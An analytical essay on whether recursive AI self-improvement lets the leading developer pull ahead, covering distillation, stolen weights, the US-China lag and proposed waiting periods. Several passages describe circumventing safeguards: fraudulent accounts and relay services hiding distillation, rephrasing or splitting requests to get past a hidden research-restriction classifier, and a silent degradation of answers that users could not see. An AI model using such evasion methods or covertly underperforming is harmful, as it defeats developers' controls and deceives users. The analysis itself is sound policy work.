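The economist Parker Whitfill has questioned the common assumption that RSI would entrench whichever developer is ahead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then releases GPT-8. A rival can rent GPT-8 and use it to build GPT-9. The rival didn't pay to develop the earlier generations, so it could take the lead after spending far less on research.

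The saving is real, but it doesn't by itself put the follower ahead, because OpenAI also has GPT-8 and had it first. To overtake OpenAI, the follower would need enough chips to train GPT-9, and data and training software good enough for GPT-8 to build on. Still, releasing a model passes on the gains from RSI to anyone who can pay for it. The follower then waits for the better tools only as long as the leader keeps them private, and a short wait keeps the final capability gap small.

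One reply is that the leader can hold GPT-8 back. It could instead sell a much weaker general model, an agent that is good at only one kind of work, or products that its AI has made. To do this, the leader must manage without the income from its best model. Every other developer at the same level must also hold back, because a follower needs only one of them to sell.

The leader could instead sell GPT-8 but ration it. Rationing would work if automated AI research takes far more model time than ordinary business use, which is doubtful at today's scale. A follower with 1,000 researchers could match the median OpenAI researcher's use of models for about $600,000 a day, or $150 million over 250 working days. A cap low enough to prevent this would probably also affect large business customers. Rationing would work better if research eventually needed millions of agents at once, but the leader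 would still have to identify which accounts belonged to the same follower.

The leader could also forbid competing uses. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that OpenAI's terms already restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. Such terms are useful only if the leader can detect a breach and enforce the contract where the follower is based. Breaches are hard to detect when the model is used for research, because fixing a rival's training code looks much like fixing a university's.

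### Training on the leader's outputs

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger "teacher" many questions or tasks, keeps the best answers, and trains its own "student" model on them. The student keeps what it has learned even if the follower later loses access to the teacher. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this lets a follower reuse the result of one expensive query. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on those examples.

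Epoch AI thinks that distillation can make a follower's computing power go several times further, and guesses that this shrinks a tenfold disadvantage without removing it. The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the saving in initial training was several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. A difference that large suggests that the gain depends heavily on what the test measures. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text, but distillation was only part of its training process.

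Distillation takes a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training.

A small student cannot hold all of its teacher's knowledge. R1 answers 71.5% of the GPQA questions correctly, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters got 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion got 33.8%. A student also cannot learn everything by imitation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by someone at the AI developer Zyphra, which also distils other companies' models, describes distilled data as mostly a "cold start". The larger gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems with checkable answers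 and learns from its successes. Lambert also thinks broad reasoning ability usually needs this kind of practice on a large scale. A follower that copies another model therefore still needs its own practice problems and the chips to run them.

Cutting off distillation might also hurt followers less than the popularity of distillation suggests. The Zyphra author suspects that Chinese laboratories learn from models because paying human experts is slow and expensive. China has plenty of experts who could write the same material, so without American models to copy, the laboratories would pay more and wait longer, but they could still get their models started.

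### Stolen weights

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who steals them has the whole model, free of usage limits and terms of service, and can use it for research or train it further. Withholding a model or rationing access to it doesn't protect it from theft.

Stolen weights, however, come without the data, software and experience that produced them, and the thief needs many chips to run the model on a large scale. A follower six months behind would catch up on the day of the theft. If the leader then produced a new generation every month, the follower would be six generations behind after half a year, unless it could improve the model at the same pace or steal again. A theft during a fast takeoff would therefore be worth most to a rival that already had plenty of chips and a strong research organisation.

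### A field that accelerates together

These routes can also accelerate the whole field if improvements travel between developers and back again, even though no single developer could accelerate on its own. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows this by extending its reproduction number for AI research to several developers.

The paper arranges the feedback in a table of numbers, the matrix **K**:

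*K*(*i*, *j*) = *g*(*i*, *j*) / *σ*(*i*)

Here *g*(*i*, *j*) is how much an improvement at developer *j* raises the research productivity of developer *i*, and *σ*(*i*) is how quickly further progress gets harder for *i*. The entries with *i* = *j* are each developer's feedback on itself. The spectral radius of **K** is the factor by which the matrix multiplies an improvement in each round, once many rounds have passed. If it is above 1, the field amplifies improvements.

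Suppose there are two identical laboratories, and each improvement at one leads to further improvements there worth 0.8 times as much. In isolation, an improvement worth 1 leads to improvements worth 0.8, then 0.64, and the effect dies away. If each improvement also leads to improvements worth 0.3 times as much at the other laboratory, an improvement worth 1 at the first leads to 0.8 there and 0.3 at the second, a total of 1.1. The next round totals 1.21, so the field as a whole has become self-amplifying.

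In the same example, the difference between the two laboratories is multiplied by 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5, in each round, so the lead shrinks while the field accelerates. If each laboratory had a feedback of 1.2 on itself and got only 0.1 from the other, the difference would be multiplied by 1.1 and the lead would grow. With two identical laboratories, a lead grows only if each one's feedback on itself exceeds the feedback it gets from the other by more than 1.

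Secrecy can also hurt the laboratory that practises it. Suppose the first laboratory in the 0.8 and 0.3 example stops sharing but keeps learning from the second. Its improvements no longer return to it through the second laboratory, so the spectral radius falls back to 0.8 and self-amplification stops for both. A laboratory whose self-feedback is already above 1 keeps self-amplifying even if it stops sharing.

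The paper simulates three kinds of field. It places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway between today's level and the limit of the current approach, and artificial superintelligence 80% of the way to that limit.

| Field | Research effort | Feedback delay | First AGI | First superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, little exchange | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 16.5 years |
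| Open field, strong exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 12.6 years |
| Global competition, uneven exchange | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 years | 13.4 years |

The open field puts in a fifth less research effort than the closed laboratories and waits longer for each improvement to produce results. It still reaches both thresholds first, and gets from the first to the second in less than half the time the closed laboratories take. These results are illustrations, not forecasts, because the strength of the exchange is an assumption that nobody has measured. They do show that wide access and a fast takeoff are compatible, since a field could accelerate because it spreads its advances among many developers.

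### The measured lag

Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 points.

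The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a gain of 8 points should take about seven months, so the four-month lag suggests that the leaders had recently gained points faster than the trend. That would be consistent with METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic.

In the second half of the year, the strongest challenger was Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, cites index scores of 158 for Kimi K3 and 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, that five-point gap equals a little over four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same lag, citing a Mozilla study.

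Release dates make the gap look smaller. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 and seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But scaling01 rejects a face-value reading of Kimi K3's benchmark results, which would mean that the model had caught up. The time between two launches measures a lag only if the later model is as good as the earlier one. It also depends on how long each developer keeps a finished model before releasing it, so a developer that releases immediately looks closer than it is to a rival that tests its models for months.

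*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras, which are early scaling, reasoning, and agents. The analysts gave each era its own set of tests and combined the scores. They ran most of the tests themselves, and ran the open models on the software and hardware in use when each came out. In each era, open models have taken half as long as in the era before to match the era's first closed model.

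In their account, the gap repeatedly widens when one laboratory finds a new method, then closes as the others work out what it did. The halving of catch-up time is encouraging for followers, but it rests on only three eras, and it measures the time to reach the closed model that began each era. The leader may have released several better models by then, so followers could catch up with the first reasoning model in half the time and still be just as far behind the newest one.

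| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | Seven months on average, range four to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | Four months, 8 points |
| SCSP | Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 | 5 points |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's study | Chinese open-weight and US models | Four months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open models and the first closed model of each era | Time to catch up halves each era |

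A follower could also have cut its lag from nine months to four without narrowing the capability gap. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, so a nine-month lag meant a gap of 4.5 points. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag means a gap of about 4.7 points.

The lag may be growing again. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said early in 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months and cited export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation.

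These measurements exclude models that leaders have not released. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Denain, who leads Epoch AI's Insights team, doubts that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic are seeing something specific, hidden from outsiders, that would justify much greater alarm. Denain stresses that this judgement is based on incomplete information.

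### Why a benchmark gap is not a gap in work

A model can score almost as well as the leader's on a test and still be much less useful in a job. One reason is that errors compound over many steps. Suppose the leader's model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and the follower's 98%. On a test of single steps, the two models look nearly equal. On a job with 100 steps and no chance to correct mistakes, the leader's model succeeds 37% of the time and the follower's 13%.

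The difference is easier to see in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. The leader's horizon doubles about every four months, so a model four months behind can complete tasks half as long, and one seven months behind can complete tasks about 30% as long. A company that wants an agent to work alone for a day would notice the gap even if both models answered nearly all of its test questions correctly.

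Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Cloutier and colleagues observe that people design a benchmark to separate the models of its time, developers improve their scores until most models do well, and everyone moves on to another. Near the top of the scale, large differences in ability produce small differences in score. A figure such as the 2.7% performance gap from Stanford University's AI Index, reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), therefore cannot be converted into a number of months.

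Followers' models may be especially prone to scoring well on tests without doing as well on other tasks. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular tests and do worse in general. OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than the full models on tasks that need a lot of factual recall. Cloutier and colleagues say that DeepSeek-R1 caused a stir in January 2025 but that nobody used it for economically valuable work. But they consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

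In other cases, a benchmark gap overstates the practical gap, because plenty of work doesn't need the best model. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models by July. They could have rented American models instead. For such users, a follower that is good enough and much cheaper has already caught up. The remaining gap is likely to be widest on the longest and hardest tasks, which matter most to a laboratory trying to automate its own research.

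### How much of the catching up depends on the leader

If followers keep up mainly by using American models, American companies could widen the gap by cutting off their access. In an April 2026 memo quoted by the security association ASIS, the White House accused foreign groups of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

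The most detailed numbers come from Anthropic, whose allegations against four Chinese companies, collected by SCSP, total at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million of these exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which would make sense only if the new model was noticeably more valuable to copy than the previous one.

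These figures show how much followers want Claude's outputs, but not how much the outputs helped them. Moonshot made the strongest Chinese model of the summer with about an eighth of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The comparison is rough, because the figures are minimums for different periods and cover a single provider. Still, if copying explained most of the catch-up, the heaviest copier would probably be closest to the frontier. SCSP itself warns that the narrowing of the gap does not show what caused it, and acknowledges real advances in Chinese engineering.

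Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Much of the distillation in AsiaOne's account is meant for practical uses, such as inspecting parts in a factory, rather than for overtaking OpenAI. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough to use throughout manufacturing, and many of the papers describe training small models.

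Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but that a shortage of computing power holds them back. It says they have stayed close through both distillation and loopholes in export controls. Parrack (2026) likewise argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's roughly ninefold advantage in AI computing power matters more than a lead of a few months in research.

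tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased practice environments for reinforcement learning, espionage, returning staff, and the use of American models in research. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down, which today's lag cannot show.

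A simple model makes the difference concrete. Suppose a follower's speed is

*h* + *k* × gap,

where *h* is its homegrown progress in index points a year and *k* is how readily it absorbs what the leader has and it lacks. If the leader advances at speed *g*, the gap settles at (*g* − *h*)/*k*. Take a leader that gains 14 points a year and a follower 8 points behind, or about seven months.

If all of the follower's progress depends on the leader, *h* is 0 and *k* is 1.75. When the leader doubles its speed to 28 points a year, the gap settles at 16 points, which is still seven months because the follower speeds up too. If half of the follower's progress is independent of the leader and stays at 7 points a year, *k* is 0.875, and the gap settles at 24 points, or about ten months. The more independent follower falls further behind when the leader accelerates because less of its progress speeds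 up with the leader's.

The order reverses if the leader cuts the follower off. The dependent follower stops, while the half-independent one continues at 7 points a year. The order also reverses if the leader pauses but leaves access open. The half-independent follower then catches up in about nine and a half months, while the dependent one keeps getting closer without passing the leader. If the leader pauses and cuts off access, the half-independent follower takes about 14 months to catch up.

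These figures leave out any acceleration from the follower's own AI research, which would help the more independent follower. They still support the claim in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The size of the slowdown depends on the homegrown share of Chinese progress, which nobody has measured well.

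Cutting followers off is also harder than detecting a suspicious account. SCSP describes "transfer stations", services that pass requests to American models and hide who sent them. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be fairly easy to stop, but that followers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. A developer with millions of customers cannot control what all of them do with the answers. The only sure way to keep its best model's outputs from followers is not to sell them, and even then someone could steal the model itself.

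## What leading developers keep for themselves

Leading developers still need income to pay for chips, and they would lose some of it if they stopped selling their best models. But they already use better models than they sell. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because companies test models before selling them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The staff are worried about safety, but a company could make the same decision for commercial reasons.

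### Patel's argument that the gap will grow

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects a leading developer that follows its own interests to release less as recursive self-improvement proceeds, because releasing a model will cost more and bring in less.

Even if the delay before release stayed the same, it would hide more progress, because a faster field advances further each month. Patel also expects the delay to lengthen, because release takes work that research doesn't need. Staff have to build classifiers (separate AI systems that detect misuse), set up secure deployments with cloud companies, and train the model in skills that customers want, such as designing PowerPoint slides. If this work took a tenth of the leader's research effort and slowed its progress by the same share, the leader would lose about 18 days of progress over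 six months, which is tolerable now. If research moved ten times faster, the same 18 days would equal about six months of progress at today's pace.

The objection to this step is that AI can do release work too. If models write the classifiers and test the interfaces as fast as they do research, release takes the same share of effort as before. Lawyers and cloud partners would speed up less, so a weaker form of Patel's conclusion probably holds.

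Public reaction may also discourage companies from releasing models. Patel thinks AI may be only a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish, though he notes that employment data do not yet show this happening. Once each release threatens another group of workers, companies may fear that governments will punish releases but overlook internal use of the same capabilities. The US government has already interrupted one release. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to its newest models on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, following an export-control directive, and later restored it. But secrecy protects a company only while the law does not cover internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to be able to block dangerous internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

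Finally, Patel argues that a company that reached superintelligence first would earn far more in the long run than it could by selling somewhat more of today's models. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. Training, experiments and this internal use together take more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power.

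Customers therefore get less than 30% of Anthropic's computing power. If Anthropic stopped serving them, it would have at most 1.43 times (1/0.7) as much computing power for its own work, and it would lose the income that helps pay for all of it. That isn't worthwhile while investors expect sales to grow, though a fast takeoff could change this.

A cheaper option for a leading developer is to keep its best model and sell the next best. It then loses only the extra that customers would have paid for the better one. Patel's argument is stronger for this case, which doesn't require any company to abandon its customers.

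### What pushes models out

A developer that withholds its best model and sells its second-best will lose few customers as long as the older model still beats everything else on the market. Once a rival releases a model as good as the withheld one, customers can switch, and withholding no longer keeps that level of capability from the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only a month after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, so neither company could assume that its customers lacked a good alternative.

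Competition keeps frontier models on sale as long as competitors stay close. This pressure would weaken in the situation Patel describes, because a leader several generations ahead could withhold its newest models and still sell the best model on the market.

Demand for the best model is strong. In its launch announcement, Anthropic set Fable 5's price per million tokens at $10 for input and $50 for output, which was less than half what the restricted model before it had cost. The company expected so much demand that it planned to remove Fable from its subscription plans after two weeks and charge for use until it had more capacity. A shortage of capacity also limits research, since chips that serve customers cannot run experiments.

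Customer data is a weaker reason to release a model than people often suppose. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days but has promised not to train new models on it. The company uses this data to find attacks and to make its classifiers block fewer harmless requests. Both uses help a developer release models safely, but they are of little use to one that has decided not to release them.

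BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) describes laboratories as also under pressure from investors who want new models, which they are trying to balance against safety. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, thinks competition easily overrides caution. He compares Anthropic's caution in the spring of 2026 with OpenAI's 2019 announcement that its model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and describes Anthropic's later general release as the same model with some guardrails added.

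### From Claude Mythos to Claude Fable

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review. It published the model's *System Card* (2026) on 7 April but did not put the model on general sale. Because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic gave access only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had an equally good tool. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks.

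On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, went on general sale with classifiers that pass certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without switching to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

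For most customers, the gap almost closed in June, though Anthropic's staff may have had something better by then. It stayed open for customers such as biochemists, who paid the same price as others for a weaker model. In a later post about its biology safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

These dates show that staff had Mythos Preview 42 days before the first Glasswing partners and 105 days before the public got a model of that class, Fable 5. But Fable 5 was a different model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions extensive internal use before release. The 105 days are therefore a rough measure of how long the public waited for that level of ability, not of how long Anthropic kept one model to itself.

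OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. The 105-day wait in 2026 was only half as long, though the comparison is loose because the GPT-4 wait is counted from the end of training. The capability gap between the unreleased model and public ones was about the same. At the growth rates Epoch AI found for the two periods, its index rose 3.5 points in seven months before reasoning models and now rises 4 points in 105 days. If the frontier moved at 28 points a year, a 105-day wait would mean a gap of 8 points.

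Patel's first step therefore fits the record, but his prediction of longer delays doesn't yet. The two cases can't settle whether that prediction is right, because a model that a company never releases has no release date from which to measure a delay.

The private period was also long enough to be useful. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported from Mythos Preview dates from March, before even the Glasswing partners had access, so only Anthropic could have benefited from the model in those weeks.

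### The limit on frontier AI research

When Anthropic released Fable, outsiders did not get everything that its own researchers had. The launch announcement lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas the model's new classifiers cover. The system card adds a fourth, the acceleration of frontier AI development. Its examples are building pretraining pipelines, building software for training across many machines, and designing AI chips. According to the card, the vast majority of AI research should be unaffected.

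In the first version of the restriction, the model still answered, but Anthropic used interventions to make it less effective. Fortune (2026) quotes the system card as saying that this was "not visible to the user". Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Few customers build frontier models, so a restriction could affect almost no traffic and still matter a great deal to those who do.

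Researchers objected that they could no longer tell whether a poor result was a failure of the tool or a deliberate restriction. Anthropic apologised and changed the rule within two days, as Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 now answers flagged requests and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason by default. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category entirely.

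Anthropic said it kept the safeguard secret because users can probe a visible one until they find a way around it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable to speed up their own models. Such probing is a reason to doubt this, because a developer that sees which requests fail can rephrase them or divide a project into pieces that look like ordinary engineering.

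The system card says the limit exists because Anthropic worries about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. The classifiers also enforce Anthropic's terms of service against the developers most willing to break them. The safety concern may be sincere, but the limit also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, and it applies to careful rivals as well as careless ones.

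For frontier research, the gap did not close at all in June. Anthropic's researchers could use the full model, while a competitor's request went to Opus 4.8. Counting the days until release does not capture this restriction, because the public can have a model without permission to use it for the work that would let a rival catch up.

### One model ahead

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote on 5 September that GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux added that OpenAI had brought some plans forward by six months because productivity had jumped so much. Liberty (2026) quotes the post in *Living One Model Ahead* and asks whether such a private lead compounds faster than it spreads to others.

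Sottiaux was promoting a product that had just gone on sale and did not say when staff first had Astra, so the length of the head start is unknown. The plans were for things to ship to customers, so the advantage extended beyond research. A company that uses a better model first can also be first to offer the products that the next customers will want.

Three days later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, found with a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI was already using a better model than the one its customers had just received. A release can therefore leave the gap between developer and customers as wide as before, if the developer has a new model ready when it sells the old one. The timing doesn't show that Astra helped to build the newer model.

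Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, according to Liberty. The model it buys from Anthropic, a rival, may be a generation behind the one Anthropic itself uses. Meta could make up some of the difference by using the model better. Liberty suggests that a company may achieve more with a weaker model built deeply into its work than with a stronger one it is slow to adopt.

The mathematical results also show how a developer can sell a model's benefits without selling the model. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced by an unreleased research version of Claude. Anyone can read the proof, but only Anthropic decides what that model works on next. Mills reports that some people see a general solution in keeping frontier models inside the companies and giving outsiders products for business, science and other fields. Such products could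 spread many benefits widely, but developers would keep control over the models and therefore over the next round of AI research.

### Three proposals for the first months of a new model

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. No one could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Patel would start a 90-day wait only when the public can use the model. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose thread Willison quotes, would bar the laboratory with the top-ranked model from using it for frontier research and give everyone else access.

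These rules would have made a large difference if they had applied to the Mythos models. For the dates below, we assume that training ended on 24 February, treat Mythos Preview and Fable 5 as one model, and ignore the June suspension.

| Rule | Anthropic could use the model for frontier research from | Rivals could use it for frontier research |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in 2026 | 24 February | No |
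| Amodei, 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May | After the wait, if Anthropic allowed it |
| Patel, 90 days from release | 7 September | After the wait, if Anthropic allowed it |
| Howard | The day another model outranked it | Yes, as soon as they had access |

**Amodei's waiting period** would not directly widen access. A developer could keep its model from the public during and after the wait, and use it for any purpose except improving frontier models. Liberty points out that a better model also improves a company's software, chips and infrastructure, which then help it build the next model. A regulator would have to decide how much of that work the rule covers. If all developers wait equally long, the leader stays about as many months ahead, but slower progress makes those months a smaller lead in capability.

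Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait on its own, as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on the capabilities of future models. It has also delayed its next training run. If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview, the wait would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before Glasswing began.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that even if six more generations separate us from uncontrollable AI, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days. This overstates the delay because it assumes that progress stops while Anthropic waits, when researchers can carry on with the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasts that a 14-day wait throughout a takeoff would postpone the full automation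 of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain and assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, which a real law might not achieve.

Patel's amendment would do the most for ordinary users. At present, preparing a release takes effort away from research. Under the amendment, a developer that delayed a release would also delay using the model to build a successor, so it would have little incentive to hide its best model. Rivals would gain less, because Patel would accept public models that refuse frontier research, so that foreign adversaries could not use them for recursive self-improvement while American companies wait.

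Patel argues on safety grounds that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its own successor, so developers must solve the problems of public release before trusting it with that job. This is convincing for models that deceive their users or escape monitoring. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The argument is less convincing for misuse. A model that would help a determined user design a biological weapon is much less dangerous among a few hundred known researchers than among millions of strangers.

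Ninety days of public use without incident would also prove little about research use. AdamYedidia, who otherwise found the essay very convincing, raises this doubt. Patel's own concession strengthens it, because a public model that refuses frontier research is never tested on the research it would do afterward.

The main risk is that the rule would reward developers for rushing their safeguards. Patel wants laboratories to take the time they need to build them, but they would lose a week of research with their best model for each extra week of testing. Before Fable's launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. A developer in a hurry could use very broad filters, as Anthropic did in biology, or risk releasing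 the model with inadequate safeguards. Keeping the model private would not remove the danger. The Fable system card acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

Howard's proposal would help rivals the most. Howard made it the day before Anthropic made its Fable limits visible, and accused the company of choosing the opposite of the safe path by using its top model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Howard meant the proposal as a challenge to companies that say they want to slow RSI, though Howard doesn't want to slow it.

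The frontier could keep advancing under this rule, although Howard claims it would, by definition, stop. Suppose two equally skilled developers each need three months to build a new generation with the best model available. The second uses the leader's model, overtakes the leader after three months, and is then barred in turn. The former leader uses the new model to regain the lead three months later. The frontier advances as fast as before, but neither company gets more than one generation ahead. If the second developer needs four months, progress slows by a quarter while it is building.

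The rule would therefore do more to limit concentration than to slow development. It would also give the strongest research tool to every developer, including those with the weakest safeguards, which is the danger Anthropic cites for its limit on Fable. Enforcing the rule would require knowing whose model is best. A laboratory could evade the ban by keeping its strongest model private and unranked, so inspectors would need access to internal models.

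Developers would still be unequal even if they could all use the same model. OpenAI ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A rival with full access to the same model could repeat that kind of work only if it could pay for as many agents and enough chips were available to run them.

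## Who has the compute to use or repeat a breakthrough

Developers divide their computing power, or compute, among three uses. Training produces a finished model. Developers also run experiments to decide what to put into a training run, mostly by testing ideas on smaller models. Inference means running a finished model, either to answer customers or to do the developer's own work. A rival that obtains a discovery may avoid some of this computing, but never all three kinds.

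### What a copier saves and what it still pays for

A developer that copies an algorithm mainly avoids the experiments needed to discover it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. A competitor that learned what works could repeat OpenAI's results for much less.

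Even the final training run is large for most followers. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says that Anthropic pretrained Mythos for about two months on chips that draw less than 200 megawatts. The leading Chinese laboratories, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts of chips each. With a complete recipe and equally good chips, the biggest of them could probably repeat that run, but it would have almost no compute left for anything else during those two months.

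An algorithm can also help a small developer less than a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The estimated saving was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers were using in 2017.

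Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from this research that pretraining algorithms have improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to 7.6-fold and 98-fold, so a small developer that adopted every improvement would still have fallen further behind the frontier by a factor of 13. The figures for large models are extrapolations, though, because the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

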